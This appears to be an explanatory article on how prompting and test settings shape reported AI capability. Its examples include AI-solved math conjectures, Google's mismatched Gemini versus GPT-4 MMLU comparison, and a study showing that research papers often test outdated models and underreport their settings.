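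An expert's prompt might even have made the model less likely to solve this problem. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Terence Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and that they had taken "a slight wrong turn at move one". The model instead used a formula that was well known in related areas. A mathematician who advised the model on how to begin would probably have recommended the standard moves.

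Experts were still needed after the model had produced the proof. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had tried to prove the same conjecture, called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Price could tell only that it looked right. An ordinary user got the proof from an ordinary prompt, but would have had trouble checking it without an expert.

GPT-5.4 Pro sometimes needed more than one prompt. According to a commenter on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #858*, the page for a related question, applying the same idea with the model didn't work in a single prompt, and the solution came from a long exchange with several copies of it.

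OpenAI's methods seem to have become simpler during 2026. In February it attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, and thought at least five of its answers were probably correct. Its staff intervened by hand during the attempts, and *First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) includes prompts meant to imitate those interventions. In October the company published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. On average, they took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal).

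This is good evidence that a strong model no longer needs elaborate management to get new results. It doesn't show that management has stopped helping, because the problems and models in February, July and October were different. "One prompt" can also mean anything from Price's bare question to the 700-word text for the cycle double cover conjecture.

The October release involved a different kind of search. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is about one group for every eleven problems, so someone who picked an open problem and pasted it in should expect to be disappointed most of the time, even though the model had produced hundreds of successes.

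Readers can't make this calculation without the number of attempts. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems at a cost of less than $2,000 each. In the blog post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. He also quoted a prompt that Anthropic had used to search for weaknesses in cryptography, which told the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". So at least two leading companies were still urging their models on in the summer of 2026.

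### Who was ahead in December 2023?

When prompts affect scores, a company can choose the prompts in a comparison as well as the model. The standard example comes from Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023. Google announced that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and compared this with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, although the two scores came from different methods. GPT-4 saw five worked examples and then answered. Gemini wrote 32 chains of thought for each question, and the software took the most common answer if enough of them agreed. Otherwise it used the answer the model gave when it always picked the most probable token.

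Google's technical report had the other two figures:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| 32 chains of thought | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 was ahead by 2.7 points with the first method, and Gemini was ahead by 2.7 points with the second. Google labelled the methods, so careful readers could see the mismatch, but the headline comparison gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points, which neither method produced. The 90.0% was a valid measure of what Gemini could do with a lot of computing, but it was a mistake to compare it with GPT-4's score from a method that used less.

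Both models are long obsolete, but people made the same mistake again when they compared GPT-6 Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 with an older model's score from a plainer harness.

### How far research papers lag behind

Academic papers more often err in the other direction, by testing an old or weak model and drawing conclusions about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this in 18,574 papers from 2022 to early 2026, of which they could read 4,766 in full. They compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time of the tests, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

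The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap was growing by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than a fifth of the full papers gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests took place 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead cuts the median gap to 3.83 points. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median was 3.52 points. These papers may be more careful than the rest in other ways, but the typical gap could well be nearer 4 points than 10.

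The settings were even harder to establish than the dates. About 72% of the full papers described their prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those that tested a model able to use tools reported whether it had access to any. Barely 1% reported every setting that applied. The researchers estimated that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI as a whole instead of about the models tested.

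Several modest handicaps can add up to a large one. If nine settings each preserve 90% of what a model could do, and their effects are independent, the result is

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

of its full performance. Gringras and Salahshoor work through such a case for a test of repairing software, on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. They estimate that an older model with poor settings would get 9.9%. Only three of their nine steps rest on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model, so the calculation is best read as an illustration.

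Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether researchers who conclude that AI fails had picked weaker models to test than those who reach positive conclusions, and found no significant difference. They don't claim that the papers' results are wrong. A better model with better settings might fail at the same task, and finding out would require a new test.

### Rewriting two claims

Their example of a misleading conclusion is "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", in an imaginary paper that tested only GPT-4o mini. The model had no worked examples, no tools and no access to the web. With made-up figures and a made-up date, an accurate version might be:

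In March 2025, GPT-4o mini named the correct diagnosis in 52 of 100 written cases, while doctors who read the same cases named it in 71. The model answered each case once, without examples, tools or web search.

This version still supports a decision not to use GPT-4o mini in that way, but not a decision in late 2026 against using a newer model with access to medical literature. It also leaves out the word "fail", because readers can judge for themselves whether 52 against 71 is a failure. The exact prompt won't fit in an abstract, but it can go in an appendix.

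The opposite kind of claim needs the same treatment. "AI can prove conjectures that have defeated mathematicians for 50 years" is true, but it suggests that anyone with such a conjecture can now get a proof. For the cycle double cover conjecture, this would be more accurate:

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture. Its prompt of about 700 words allowed up to 64 agents, asked for at least 8 hours of work and listed mistakes to check for, but did not recommend a method of proof.

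A complete statement would include how many other prompts and conjectures OpenAI had tried with the same model. The result is good evidence of how the model will do on the next conjecture if this was the only attempt, but much weaker evidence if it was the one success in 200. A mathematician should know which it was before paying for 64 agents to work on a favourite problem.
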